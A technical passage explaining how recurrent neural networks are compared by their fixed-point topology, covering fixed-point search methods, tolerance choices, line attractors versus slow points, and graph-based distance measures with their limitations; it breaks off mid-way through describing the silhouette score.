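# Comparing recurrent neural networks by their fixed-point topology, and when a match says little about what they compute

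## Recurrent networks, fixed points and what counts as the same computation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network with feedback. At each time step it computes a new internal state from its previous state and the current input, so its output can depend on an input from many steps earlier. Neuroscientists use RNNs as models of brain circuits. They train a network on a task like one that an animal performs in the laboratory, then analyze the trained network to learn how it works. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) explain in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* that the appeal is largely practical. A trained network runs quickly, accepts any input and has equations that anyone can study, whereas a living circuit is hard to record from and nobody knows its exact equations.

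Training specifies what a recurrent network must produce but not how it produces it. To find out how, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated the trained network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through a space, and looked for its fixed points, where the motion stops. The fixed points and the routes between them give a rough picture of how the network works. Researchers have since used these pictures to decide whether two networks trained on the same task perform the same computation.

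### States, fixed points and stability

An RNN with N units has an update rule and a readout:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = C h_t + d

Here x_t is the input at step t, and h_t is the state, the list of all N unit activities at that step. The output y_t is a weighted sum of those activities plus a constant. In the simplest architecture, F multiplies the previous state and the input each by its own weight matrix, adds the results, and passes each entry through a squashing function such as tanh. Gated architectures (commonly the LSTM and the GRU) have a more elaborate F but can compute the output in the same way. We can picture the state as a point in a space with N axes, and a run of the network as a path through it.

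For a constant input x, a fixed point is a state p that the update leaves unchanged, meaning that F(p, x) = p. Fixed points depend on x, so a network has one set of them for each constant input, and any comparison between networks has to be made at a stated input.

A network with a single unit illustrates most of the main ideas. Its update is h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + 3x_t), where the input x_t is zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. At zero input, the network has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. The outer two are attractors, because each step shrinks a nearby state's distance from them to about a sixth of what it was. The fixed point at 0 is a repeller, because each step roughly doubles a nearby state's distance from it. It separates the states that settle at +0.96 from those that settle at −0.96. A pulse of +1 that arrives while the state is at −0.96 moves it to about +0.80,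 and it then settles at +0.96, so the unit has stored the sign of the last pulse.

The numbers "a sixth" and "double" are eigenvalues. In a network of many units, the motion close to a fixed point p is approximately linear, so each step multiplies a small deviation from p by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at p. An eigenvalue is the factor by which this matrix stretches deviations along one direction, its eigenvector. Deviations along that direction die out if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add a rotation. The magnitude also sets a time scale. After 20 steps, 12 per cent of a deviation is left with an eigenvalue of 0.9, and 98 per cent with 0.999. Many papers write the network in continuous time instead, where deviations die out if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grow if it is positive.

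In two or more dimensions, a fixed point can attract along some directions and repel along others, in which case it is called a saddle. A saddle with a single unstable direction can act as a switch. Sussillo and Barak point out that it can gather states from a large region and send them to one of two attractors, depending on which side they leave from.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop of states that the network goes round repeatedly, with no fixed point on the loop. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. States off the line return to it and states on it stay put, so position along the line can hold a graded quantity such as a running total. The eigenvalue along the line is 1, which requires exact tuning, and trained networks only approximate it. A slow point is a state that moves so little per step that it is indistinguishable from a fixed point over the length of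 a task.

### Two standard tasks

In the 3-bit flip-flop task, the network has three input channels and three outputs. Each input is zero except for pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel, regardless of pulses on the other two, so the network must be able to store eight different combinations of signs.

Three unconnected copies of the one-unit network would solve it. Each copy can rest at its low, middle or high fixed point, which gives 27 combinations. The eight with no unit at its middle point are attractors, at the corners of a cube. Twelve have one unit at its middle point and one unstable direction, and each lies on an edge between two attractors whose memories differ by one bit. Six have two unstable directions and lie on the faces, and the last has three and lies at the centre.

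Trained networks come close to this picture even though nobody designed them to. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, more than the twelve edges of a cube, because some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used its saddles, they took one transition and raised the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's state passed closer and closer to the saddle, until the pulse was large enough to move it to the other memory. The example network in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) also had eight attractors,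 with saddles of one, two and three unstable directions, as in the ideal cube. The eight attractors therefore recur, but the number and type of saddles are less consistent, and a comparison that counts every fixed point will include that difference.

Context-dependent integration, the other standard task, comes from an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Monkeys saw a field of coloured moving dots, and a cue told them to judge either the motion or the colour. In the version for networks, the network receives two noisy input streams and a cue, and must add up the stream that the cue selects and ignore the other. Some versions ask for the running total, and others, including the original, ask for a final choice of +1 or −1. The network that Mante and colleagues trained had an approximate line attractor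 in each context. Evidence from the selected stream moved the network's state along the line. When evidence from the other stream pushed the state off the line, it returned to about where it had been.

### Three senses of "the same computation"

In the weakest sense, two networks perform the same computation if they have the same training behaviour, meaning that their outputs agree, to within the error allowed in training, on the kind of inputs used in training. Any two networks that have learned the task well meet this standard, so it cannot distinguish between them.

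A stricter sense is the same wider behaviour, which requires the outputs to agree also on inputs outside the training range and after disturbances, such as longer delays, weaker pulses, more noise or a direct change to the network's state. This sense is definite only once someone specifies which inputs and disturbances to include, because two networks may agree for every delay up to ten times the trained one and differ at a hundred times.

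Two networks have the same mechanism only if they store and transform information internally in the same way. For example, both might hold a bit as an attractor and change it by pushing the network's state past a saddle. How similar they must be depends on how finely one describes the mechanism, and a good deal of disagreement about whether networks "found the same solution" stems from describing it at different levels of detail.

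A network of two neurons is enough to show that the same training behaviour guarantees neither of the stricter senses. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained such a network to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10, with no input and only four trainable weights. Training from 10,000 random initialisations produced qualitatively different solutions, and the paper describes three of them. One network has a stable fixed point near the target, so its state arrives and stays there. Another has a limit cycle that passes near the target, so its state keeps circling. In the third, the state passes through the target and then decays towards zero. All three are equally good at time 10, and the task does not specify what should happen afterwards, when their behaviour diverges.

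Showing that two systems share a mechanism is harder than showing that they behave the same way, and even recordings of internal activity may not settle the question. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to the activity of neurons in monkeys performing context-dependent integration. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted the data as well as one in which context subtly changed the inputs.

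### The proxy claim

Comparing two networks directly by their weights is difficult. A network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, and renumbering the units rearranges the weight matrix without changing what the network does. Two networks trained from different random starts will not match entry by entry, even if they work identically.

The next candidate is representational geometry, the arrangement of a network's states in space as it responds to a set of inputs. Measures such as SVCCA and CKA score how well the responses of two networks line up, allowing for transformations such as rotation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that these scores grouped networks by architecture and squashing function, even though every network had learned its task. In one comparison, on context-dependent integration, untrained networks, which could not do the task, resembled trained ones with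 the same squashing function more closely than trained networks with different functions resembled each other. These scores are therefore a poor guide to whether two networks perform the same computation.

Fixed-point topology leaves out most of what causes these problems. It consists of the number of fixed points, their stability and the connections between them, without distances, angles or speeds. Stretching a cube of eight attractors, tilting it or spreading it over different units does not change its topology. The claim based on fixed-point topology is that if two networks trained on the same task have the same topology at the same constant inputs, this is evidence that they share the same wider behaviour, the same mechanism, or both.

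Few papers spell it out in that form, and they seldom say which of the stricter senses they mean. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that topology varied far less between architectures than geometry did, titled the relevant part of their methods "Fixed point topology to assess computation" and wrote, with some caution, that the shared structure "often appears universal". Later authors have been firmer. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) describe networks that look distinct but often share one dynamical solution, "as revealed by fixed-point topology", although they go on to construct networks that break the pattern. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), reports that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". Inferring equivalence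 from a shared topology can go wrong in two directions.

Two networks can have the same fixed-point topology and still respond differently to input. Suppose a second copy of the one-unit memory has an input weight of 5 instead of 3. At zero input both networks have the same update formula, so their fixed points, eigenvalues and the routes between the fixed points are identical. A full-size pulse flips both networks, but a half-size pulse flips only the second. The state needs a push of about 1.9 to cross the border, and a half-size pulse delivers 1.5 in the first network and 2.5 in the second. If training used only full-size pulses, neither the networks' behaviour during training nor their topology would reveal this difference.

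Networks with the same fixed-point topology can also differ in mechanism. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out the ways a system with a line attractor can do context-dependent integration. A pulse of evidence shifts the state along the line by the dot product s · i, where i is the direction in which the pulse pushes the state and s, the selection vector, summarizes how the recurrent dynamics turn that push into lasting movement. The shift must be larger when the evidence is relevant. Between contexts, a network can change s, the part of i along the line, the part of i perpendicular to it, or any combination of the three to achieve this. All these solutions keep the line attractor, so a description that records only the line would count them as the same.

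Networks with different fixed-point topologies can also behave alike. Sussillo and Barak give a system of two equations in which a constant, *a*, determines how many fixed points exist. When *a* is negative there are two, a saddle and an attractor. They merge when *a* reaches zero, and when *a* is positive there are none. Just above zero, the state still slows almost to a standstill where the fixed points vanished, and it stays there longer the closer *a* is to zero. Two networks on either side of such a threshold would have different topologies but behave nearly the same on any task shorter than that delay. Few real tasks need permanent memory, so training puts little pressure on a network to form a true fixed point rather than a slow one. Most researchers therefore count slow points as fixed points, so the topology they report depends partly on how slow a point must be to count.

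## Finding a network's fixed points and their stability

Researchers search for a large network's fixed points numerically because they can't determine them directly from its weights. Running the network forward with a constant input leads only to attractors, and running it backward leads only to repellers. Sussillo and Barak pointed out that neither approach finds the saddles that switch a network between memories. Their method finds all three types because it uses only the speed of the network's state, not its direction.

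### Minimising the speed

For a constant input x, define

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The difference F(h, x) − h is the step that the network takes from state h, so q is half the squared length of that step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a value of the input x and hold it constant.
2. Run the trained network on its task and sample some hundreds of states from its activity.
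3. Starting from each sampled state, use a standard optimiser to change h so that q falls. The weights stay as they are.
4. Discard the searches that end with q above a chosen tolerance, and merge end points that almost coincide.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and count the eigenvalues of modulus above 1, which gives the number of unstable directions.

Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches on the flip-flop network, starting from states on trajectories that covered every transition between memories. The searches ended at the network's 26 fixed points. Golub and Sussillo released the procedure in 2018 as FixedPointFinder, a toolbox for TensorFlow.

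The one-unit network h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + x) is small enough to check by hand. At x = 0 its fixed points solve h = tanh(w·h), and its Jacobian is a single number, the slope w(1 − h²). With w = 2 the unit is the one-bit memory described earlier, with fixed points at 0, where the slope is 2, and at ±0.9575, where it is about 0.17. Running the network from h = 0.3 takes the state to 0.9575. Minimising q from the same start, or from any start between about −0.44 and 0.44, leads to 0 instead, so the method can find a fixed point that the network itself moves away from. With w = 0.9 the only fixed point is 0. Its slope is 0.9, so it is an attractor, and the unit gradually loses whatever it held.

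A search can also get stuck at a point that is not fixed. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, x) − h), where J is the Jacobian and I the identity matrix. It is zero at every fixed point, but if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, it can also be zero where the network's state is still changing. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost, because it can mark the place where two fixed points have merged and disappeared. The final value of q distinguishes a ghost from a fixed point, so the choice of tolerance matters a great deal.

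### Which input to hold and where to start

In the one-unit network with w = 2, raising x from zero moves the lower attractor and the repeller towards each other. They meet at x ≈ 0.53, and above that value only the upper attractor remains. The same weights therefore give three fixed points or one, depending on the input.

Researchers usually hold constant the inputs that define a condition and set the inputs that carry signals to zero. In their study of different architectures, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the context cue constant and set the pulses and noisy streams to zero. This convention suits the flip-flop task, in which the input is zero most of the time. It also suits a task in which a constant input specifies the frequency of a sine wave. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce 51 frequencies, and for each one they found a fixed point in the middle of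 the oscillation that existed only under the input for that frequency.

Setting the input to zero is a less natural choice when a signal arrives throughout the trial. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reanalysed the 100-unit network that Mante and colleagues had trained on context-dependent integration. With the sensory inputs at zero, a single stable fixed point governs the region where trials begin. With constant sensory inputs switched on, an unstable fixed point separates two stable ones, one for each choice, and the unstable point's position depends on the evidence. Comparing such networks at zero input would describe them before the evidence arrives and miss the arrangement of fixed points that produces the decision. The easiest safeguard is to repeat the search at the average input.

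Starting from visited states keeps the search in the small part of the space that the network uses. But activity lingers near attractors, so a plain random sample may contain few states near the saddles. Sussillo and Barak reduced that risk by deliberately covering every transition. The search is still likely to miss fixed points far from the visited states, and software may discard those it does find. The Python package rnntoolkit, for example, excludes distant points by default. These omissions do little harm to an account of the trained behaviour, but they matter more for the network's wider behaviour, because a large disturbance could push the state to an attractor that is missing from the list.

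The final description may omit even a fixed point that the search finds. At the four slowest frequencies of the sine-wave task, Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the oscillation. They based their account on the central one, which matched the other 47 frequencies. This choice is sensible for explaining the oscillation, but counting both points would give those four frequencies a different topology from the rest.

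Merging duplicate fixed points also requires a distance threshold, which is 0.001 by default in rnntoolkit. The canns package measures distance over state and input together and keeps the slowest point in each cluster. A threshold that is too large merges an attractor with a nearby saddle, and one that is too small counts the same fixed point several times.

### How slow a point must be to count

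The tolerances in use differ by many orders of magnitude. Sussillo and Barak set the optimiser's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, while the default in rnntoolkit is 10⁻¹². For slow points, Sussillo and Barak accepted values of q up to 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a speed of about 0.014. Some authors define q differently, dividing the squared step by the number of units instead of by two, which makes the same tolerance 128 times looser for a network of 256 units.

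Such differences can be mistaken for differences between networks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, report that in networks trained to classify users' requests, the number and type of fixed points depend on the network's parameters and cell type (LSTM or GRU, for example). We can attribute such a finding to the networks only if we know that the search for fixed points was equally thorough for each of them.

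In the one-unit network at w = 2 and x = 0.54, just past the merger, a ghost remains near h = −0.71. The state moves only about 0.0036 per step there, so q is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The ghost therefore counts as a fixed point with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but not with one of 10⁻⁸. A state that starts at −0.9 takes roughly 40 steps to get past it, so treating the ghost as a fixed point is reasonable if trials last ten steps but wrong if they last a thousand.

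With a line of slow points, the tolerance can change the whole description. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give a network of two units that inhibit each other:

dh₁/dt = −h₁ + max(0, 1 − h₂)

dh₂/dt = −h₂ + max(0, 1 − h₁)

Every state with h₁ + h₂ = 1 and both activities non-negative is a fixed point, so the network has a perfect line attractor. In continuous time, the eigenvalue is 0 along the line and −2 across it. Almost any small change to the weights destroys the line and leaves either one attractor or two attractors with a saddle between them.

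Weakening the inhibition by 1 per cent replaces h₂ and h₁ inside the brackets with 0.99h₂ and 0.99h₁. The eigenvalue along the old line becomes −0.01, and the only true fixed point is an attractor at the centre. If the inhibition strengthens by 1 per cent, the eigenvalue becomes +0.01, the centre becomes a saddle, and the two ends of the line become attractors. Over ten units of time, the difference between the two activities shrinks by about 10 per cent in the weaker version and grows by about 10 per cent in the stronger one, unless the state reaches an end first. Either network can hold a graded value well enough for a short task.

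The tolerance on q can change which topology the search finds. In the network with weaker inhibition, the continuous-time form q = ½‖dh/dt‖² never exceeds about 5 × 10⁻⁵ along the old line. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁴ and the search stops as soon as q falls below it, starting points spread along the line all stay where they began, and the result looks like a line attractor. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹², only states within about 0.00014 of the true fixed point pass, and merging them leaves a single fixed point.

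Ságodi and colleagues explain why the looser description is still useful. If states return to the line much faster than they move along it, a standard theorem guarantees that a small enough change to a smooth system leaves a nearby curve that still attracts states, which then move slowly along it. The same holds for rings. When the researchers randomly perturbed a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction, whose fixed points form a closed ring, the ring broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points but remained an attracting loop. Classifying these networks by their number of fixed points would put them in several classes, although they all store a direction in nearly the same way.

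The paper instead measures the highest speed along the curve, which bounds how far the network is from one with a perfect continuous attractor. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) applies this measure to networks that remember the target of an eye movement and reports top speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Unlike a label such as "line attractor", a speed can be compared with the length of the task.

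Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. For each architecture they found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, spread along a curve, and other thresholds gave similar results. The count is not very informative, since more searches along a line of slow points generally yield more points. The time constants, calculated from the eigenvalues, are more informative. In the network they describe in most detail, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode decays over about 1,000 words and the next two over about 100. The network therefore retains information well along only one direction over an average review of about 175 words, during which the slowest mode keeps some 84 per cent of its value and the next two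 about 17 per cent.

### A line attractor or a slow approach to one point?

Marraffa and colleagues object to collecting slow points at all. They call the thresholds subjective and argue that the apparent line attractor in Mante and colleagues' network is a slow invariant curve. When the sensory inputs are off, states approach the stable fixed point much more slowly along one direction than along any other. That direction extends away from the fixed point as a curve, and states that start on the curve stay on it. Nearby states move quickly onto the curve and then slowly along it towards the fixed point. A search with a loose tolerance returns states along the curve as if they were a line of fixed points.

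To support this, they fitted a polynomial equation for motion along a single curve and found that it reproduced the trajectories of the 100-unit network with an error of about 5 per cent. With the sensory inputs on, a similar equation had an error of about 3 per cent. The line-attractor and slow-curve accounts make the same predictions for short delays. Over long delays, a true line attractor would keep different running totals apart indefinitely, whereas on the slow curve they all drift to the same value. Running the network for much longer than a trial, with the sensory inputs off, therefore shows which account is correct.

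Sussillo and Barak had made that kind of check on a different task, in which a network of 100 units reported the average of the last two pulses it had received. The network needed to hold two numbers, and its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet. A stricter search found two points with q around 10⁻²¹, one stable within the sheet and the other a saddle. They treated these as fixed points but conceded that they might be ghosts. In runs of 1,000 seconds from the slow points, the state drifted across the sheet in a pattern organised by these two points, whereas a normal trial took about 30 seconds. They reported both the sheet and the two points, each with its time scale, and someone comparing two networks would do well to do the same.

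Researchers also disagree about where the Jacobian gives a valid linear approximation. Marraffa and colleagues hold that it does so near a fixed point but not near a slow point. Sussillo and Barak argue that it can also work near a slow point, provided that the linear term outweighs both the leftover motion and the quadratic term. They tested this by replacing the averaging network with a patchwork of linear systems, using whichever of 2,000 slow points was closest to the current state. The patchwork followed the network with mean squared errors of 0.0067 for storing the newest pulse and 0.074 for shifting the previous one. This supports the approximation over the 20 seconds of each test, but not conclusions about where the state eventually ends up. Choosing which of many candidate points to expand around is also difficult in practice, and Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) list this among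 the method's main challenges.

### What the search misses, and exact methods

If the sign of the weight in the one-unit network is reversed, the search misses the network's long-term behaviour. With w = −2 and x = 0, the state soon settles into alternating between +0.9575 and −0.9575. Neither value is a fixed point, because the network leaves it at the next step. Every search ends at 0, a repeller, so the list of fixed points omits the alternation. Larger networks can have longer cycles, limit cycles in continuous time, or quasi-periodic motion, which combines oscillations with no common period and so never exactly repeats. q is not zero at any point along these motions. Each state in a k-step cycle is a fixed point of the update applied k times, so one can search for cycles by minimising the corresponding q for each k, but quasi-periodic motion has no such k. A simple precaution is to run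 the network for a long time from many states at the same constant input and check that each run settles at an attractor on the list.

Fixed points can be computed exactly in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear as long as the same units stay active. For each pattern of active units, the update is h_t = Wₛh_{t−1} + b, where the matrix Wₛ depends on the pattern, so the only possible fixed point is (I − Wₛ)⁻¹b. This point is a fixed point of the network if the units that are positive in it are the ones the pattern assumed. The difficulty is that M rectified units have 2^M patterns, which is more than a million for 20 units.

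Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, use an algorithm called SCYFI to avoid checking every pattern. It picks a pattern at random and solves for the candidate fixed point. If the candidate's signs do not match the pattern, SCYFI moves to the pattern they imply and solves again. It occasionally restarts from a new random pattern. For cycles, it does the same with a sequence of patterns. In a network trained on the recorded voltage of a rodent neuron, SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. An ordinary search for fixed points would have missed this cycle.

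SCYFI needs no tolerance, because each point it returns is an exact solution. It almost surely finds every fixed point if it restarts often enough, but nobody can tell from a finite run whether it has. In tests on networks built around one known fixed point, the number of patterns it had to try grew far more slowly than 2^M, though the proof of fast convergence requires conditions on the weights. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) guarantees finding every fixed point for a narrower class, piecewise-linear networks whose N × N weight matrix has a low rank R. This requires solving at most on the order of N^R systems of R equations. For 1,000 units and rank 2, that means about a million pairs of equations instead of 2^1000 patterns.

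Even with an exact method, the analyst still has to judge the time scale. With a perfect line attractor, the matrix I − Wₛ has no inverse, but a line that is off by 1 per cent gives isolated fixed points. The analyst can then tell how slowly states move there only from an eigenvalue close to 1.

A list of fixed points also omits the borders between the regions that lead to different attractors. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts from the saddles SCYFI finds and traces the set of states that flow into each one. This set forms such a border. The algorithm works backward from one linear region to the next, so it assumes that the update can be inverted. One can then use the borders to work out which disturbances would move the network from one attractor to another.

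### When only activity is available

A brain has no F to minimise, so researchers first fit a network to the recorded activity and then search that network for fixed points. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to generate a separate set of recurrent weights for a second network on each trial, so that the second network reproduces the recording. It restricts these weights to low rank because many different weight matrices could produce the same activity. It then uses a modified version of FixedPointFinder to find the fixed points.

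They checked the method on a network whose fixed points were already known. The network had been trained to remember a direction and respond after a delay. They fitted 2,880 simulated trials, treating each period of the task as a separate system. The fit explained 94 per cent of the variance, and the recovered points formed an approximate ring like the original's. However, they compared the points only by eye, so the check doesn't measure how often the method misses fixed points or finds spurious ones.

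When JEDI was fitted to 117 neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for one of eight targets, the stable fixed points clustered by reach direction, and the neural trajectories ended at them. The search used a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻¹⁵ for the simulated task. The clusters pool fixed points from weight matrices generated trial by trial, so they do not show that any single network, or the motor cortex itself, has all eight attractors. The fitted networks also receive no external input apart from noise. If another brain area had driven the activity towards its end point, the fit would have had to attribute that drive to the recurrent weights, and the search could then report an attractor that the motor cortex does not have. The JEDI paper warns that recording only some of the neurons may lead to the wrong mechanism.

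## Turning fixed points into a graph and comparing networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained too many networks to compare by eye. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task. They needed to know which fixed points lead to which and how far two networks differ, and a list of fixed points provides neither. They therefore reduced each network to a directed graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edge weights, and measured the distance between graphs.

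### From fixed points to a matrix

For the flip-flop task, the procedure is:

1. Hold the input pulses at zero and find the network's fixed points.
2. Start the network a small distance from one of them and record the fixed point where it ends up. Do this 100 times for every fixed point.
3. Fill in a matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the fraction of runs that started near point i and ended at point j.
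4. Put the points in a standard order, according to the output that the readout gives at each.
5. For two networks with matrices P and Q, compute the Euclidean distance d = √(Σ_ij (P_ij − Q_ij)²).

A run that starts near an attractor returns to it, so an attractor's row has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A run that starts near a saddle or a repeller moves away and settles at an attractor, so an unstable point's row divides its probability among two or more attractors. Links between saddles never appear, because a random start has zero probability of landing exactly on a path from one saddle to another. The ideal cube has such paths, which run from the saddle on a face to the saddles on its edges.

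The one-unit memory h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}) has three nodes. In order of output, their rows are:

- low attractor: (1, 0, 0)
- middle repeller: (½, 0, ½)
- high attractor: (0, 0, 1)

Changing the weight from 2 to 1.1 moves the attractors from ±0.96 to ±0.50, and the repeller now pushes nearby states away by 10 per cent per step instead of 100. Starting from 0.01, the original network takes six steps to get halfway to its attractor, and the new one takes about 35. The three rows stay the same, so the distance between the two networks is zero.

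In practice the distance will rarely be zero, because 100 runs give only an estimate of each probability. If the starting directions are random, the ½ in the middle row has a standard error of 0.05, and two measurements of the same one-bit network will typically be about 0.1 apart. The error adds up over rows, so for two perfect flip-flop networks with 27 fixed points each, sampling alone produces a distance of about 0.48. If one saddle in the second network led to a wrong attractor half the time, the true distance would be 0.71, which is not much larger. Measuring the same network twice is an easy way to find the distance due to sampling, and using 10,000 runs per point instead of 100 would reduce it tenfold.

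### Ordering the nodes and discarding networks

To compare two graphs fairly, we need to know which node in the first corresponds to which in the second. Finding the best match is hard in general, since there are about 10²⁸ ways to pair up 27 nodes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead sorted the nodes by the first output, then the second, then the third. This works well for the eight attractors of the flip-flop task because each has a different combination of output signs.

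The ordering is sensitive to small errors in the outputs. Four of the eight attractors have a first output of about −1, but a trained network might give −0.998 at one and −1.003 at another. Unless someone rounds the outputs first, these differences decide the order. A wrong order can make identical networks look different. In the one-bit example, swapping the low attractor and the repeller in one of two identical networks puts them 1.73 apart. Rounding does not help when several nodes have the same output, as can happen in the network of Sussillo and Barak, where some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Sorting by output also assumes that nodes with the same output play the same role, which is part of what the comparison is meant to test.

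The distance is defined only for matrices of the same size, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the most common number of fixed points for each task and discarded every network with a different number. They report that this removed less than 10 per cent of the networks, and they call the need for equal numbers of fixed points the method's "one major limitation".

The rule biases the result towards agreement. A network with an extra attractor differs from the others in the most basic topological respect, and the rule removes it before anyone measures a distance. Discarding 10 per cent of the networks would remove 19 per cent of the pairs. The discarded networks may also be unevenly spread across architectures. With four architectures of equal numbers, 10 per cent of all networks could be 40 per cent of one architecture, and the remaining networks of that architecture might then look just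 like the rest. Anyone using the method should report how many networks were dropped from each group and what was unusual about them.

Some of the discarded networks may have been ordinary ones in which the search missed a fixed point. In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) point out that the graph method depends on finding the unstable fixed points, and that Katz and Reggia's search method found a rather different set from Sussillo and Barak's. The rule therefore removes both networks that really differ and networks whose fixed points were measured wrongly, and the count alone can't distinguish them.

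A count can also be a poor summary of how well two systems match. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) describes networks trained to reproduce chaotic systems whose fixed points are known. For the five-scroll Chua system, about 73 per cent of the runs at one model size had the right number of fixed points, but averaged over all runs, about 89 per cent of the target points had a counterpart close to the right place. Even if every run with the right count matched perfectly, the others must have recovered nearly 60 per cent of the points on average, and a rule based on counts would have rejected them all. For another system, called Dadras, the larger models nearly always had the right count but put only about 60 per cent of the points in the right place. Position matters less when comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not agree, than when checking how well a network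 copies a given system.

### Line attractors and oscillations

Transition probabilities are not much use for a line attractor, because a state placed next to a point on a perfect line moves back to the line and stops where it lands, usually between two of the fixed points the search found. For context-dependent integration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore built a graph whose edges join nearest-neighbour fixed points instead. They made one such graph for each context and again compared the matrices by Euclidean distance.

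An edge in this graph means only that two points are close together, whether or not the network ever moves between them. Closeness is a geometric property, so stretching the space can change it. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, the middle point's nearest neighbour is the first. Stretching the line so that the points lie at 0, 2 and 3 makes the third its nearest neighbour. The topology is unchanged, but the distance between the two graphs is 1.41.

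The result also depends on how many points the search returned and where they fell. Suppose that 100 points fall at random along the line and each has a single edge, to its nearest neighbour. If the search is repeated on the same network, about half of the points will have their nearest neighbour on the other side, and the distance between the network's two graphs will be about 10. The expected distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of points. The networks in this task did group by squashing function, but differences in point spacing could produce that grouping even if every network had the same line attractor. Using the same number of evenly spaced points for every network would remove most of this problem, although the graph would then be a simple chain for any line.

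In the sine-wave task, there are no transitions between fixed points to count, because a state that starts near the fixed point for one input frequency spirals out to a limit cycle and never reaches another fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead compared how the fixed points for different frequencies were arranged, apparently with the same nearest-neighbour method.

A referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) objected in a published report on the paper that the key feature of this task is the limit cycle, not the fixed point. The referee added that if there is always one fixed point per condition, the structure of the task is likely to give every network an identical "topology", regardless of what the network learned. This is a good objection, because a comparison that could hardly have come out otherwise provides little evidence. The stronger evidence for the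 sine wave is that the rotation frequency of the eigenvalues at those fixed points roughly matched the requested frequency.

McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, adapted the nearest-neighbour graph to decision tasks. They trained 1,920 networks of 50 units and solved for the fixed points with the input held at each of five values between −0.5 and 0.5. They then compared the points found at inputs near zero by the pattern of their nearest neighbours. They call every fixed point an attractor, so their "attractor topology" may include unstable points. They required a speed below 10⁻⁸ for fixed points, but only below 1 for the slow points along a line attractor.

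### Reading the maps and the clustering scores

With thousands of networks there are millions of distances. Maheswaranathan and colleagues displayed them with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which plots each network as a dot on a plane so that the distances between dots approximate the distances between graphs. They coloured the tanh networks by architecture, and the networks of the simplest architecture by squashing function. If the colours form separate clumps, the architecture or squashing function affects the graph, and if they mix, it has no visible effect.

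An MDS map can mislead because a plane can't reproduce every set of distances. For example, four networks equally far from one another form a tetrahedron, which has to be distorted to lie flat. MDS also spreads the dots out however small the distances are, so a map without a scale looks the same whether the networks differ by 0.01 or by 10. The same NeurIPS referee called the maps "very weak support" for the paper's claim and asked for a number to summarise them.

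McMahan and colleagues supplied such a number, the silhouette score, and computed it from the full distances and not from the flattened map. For each network, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

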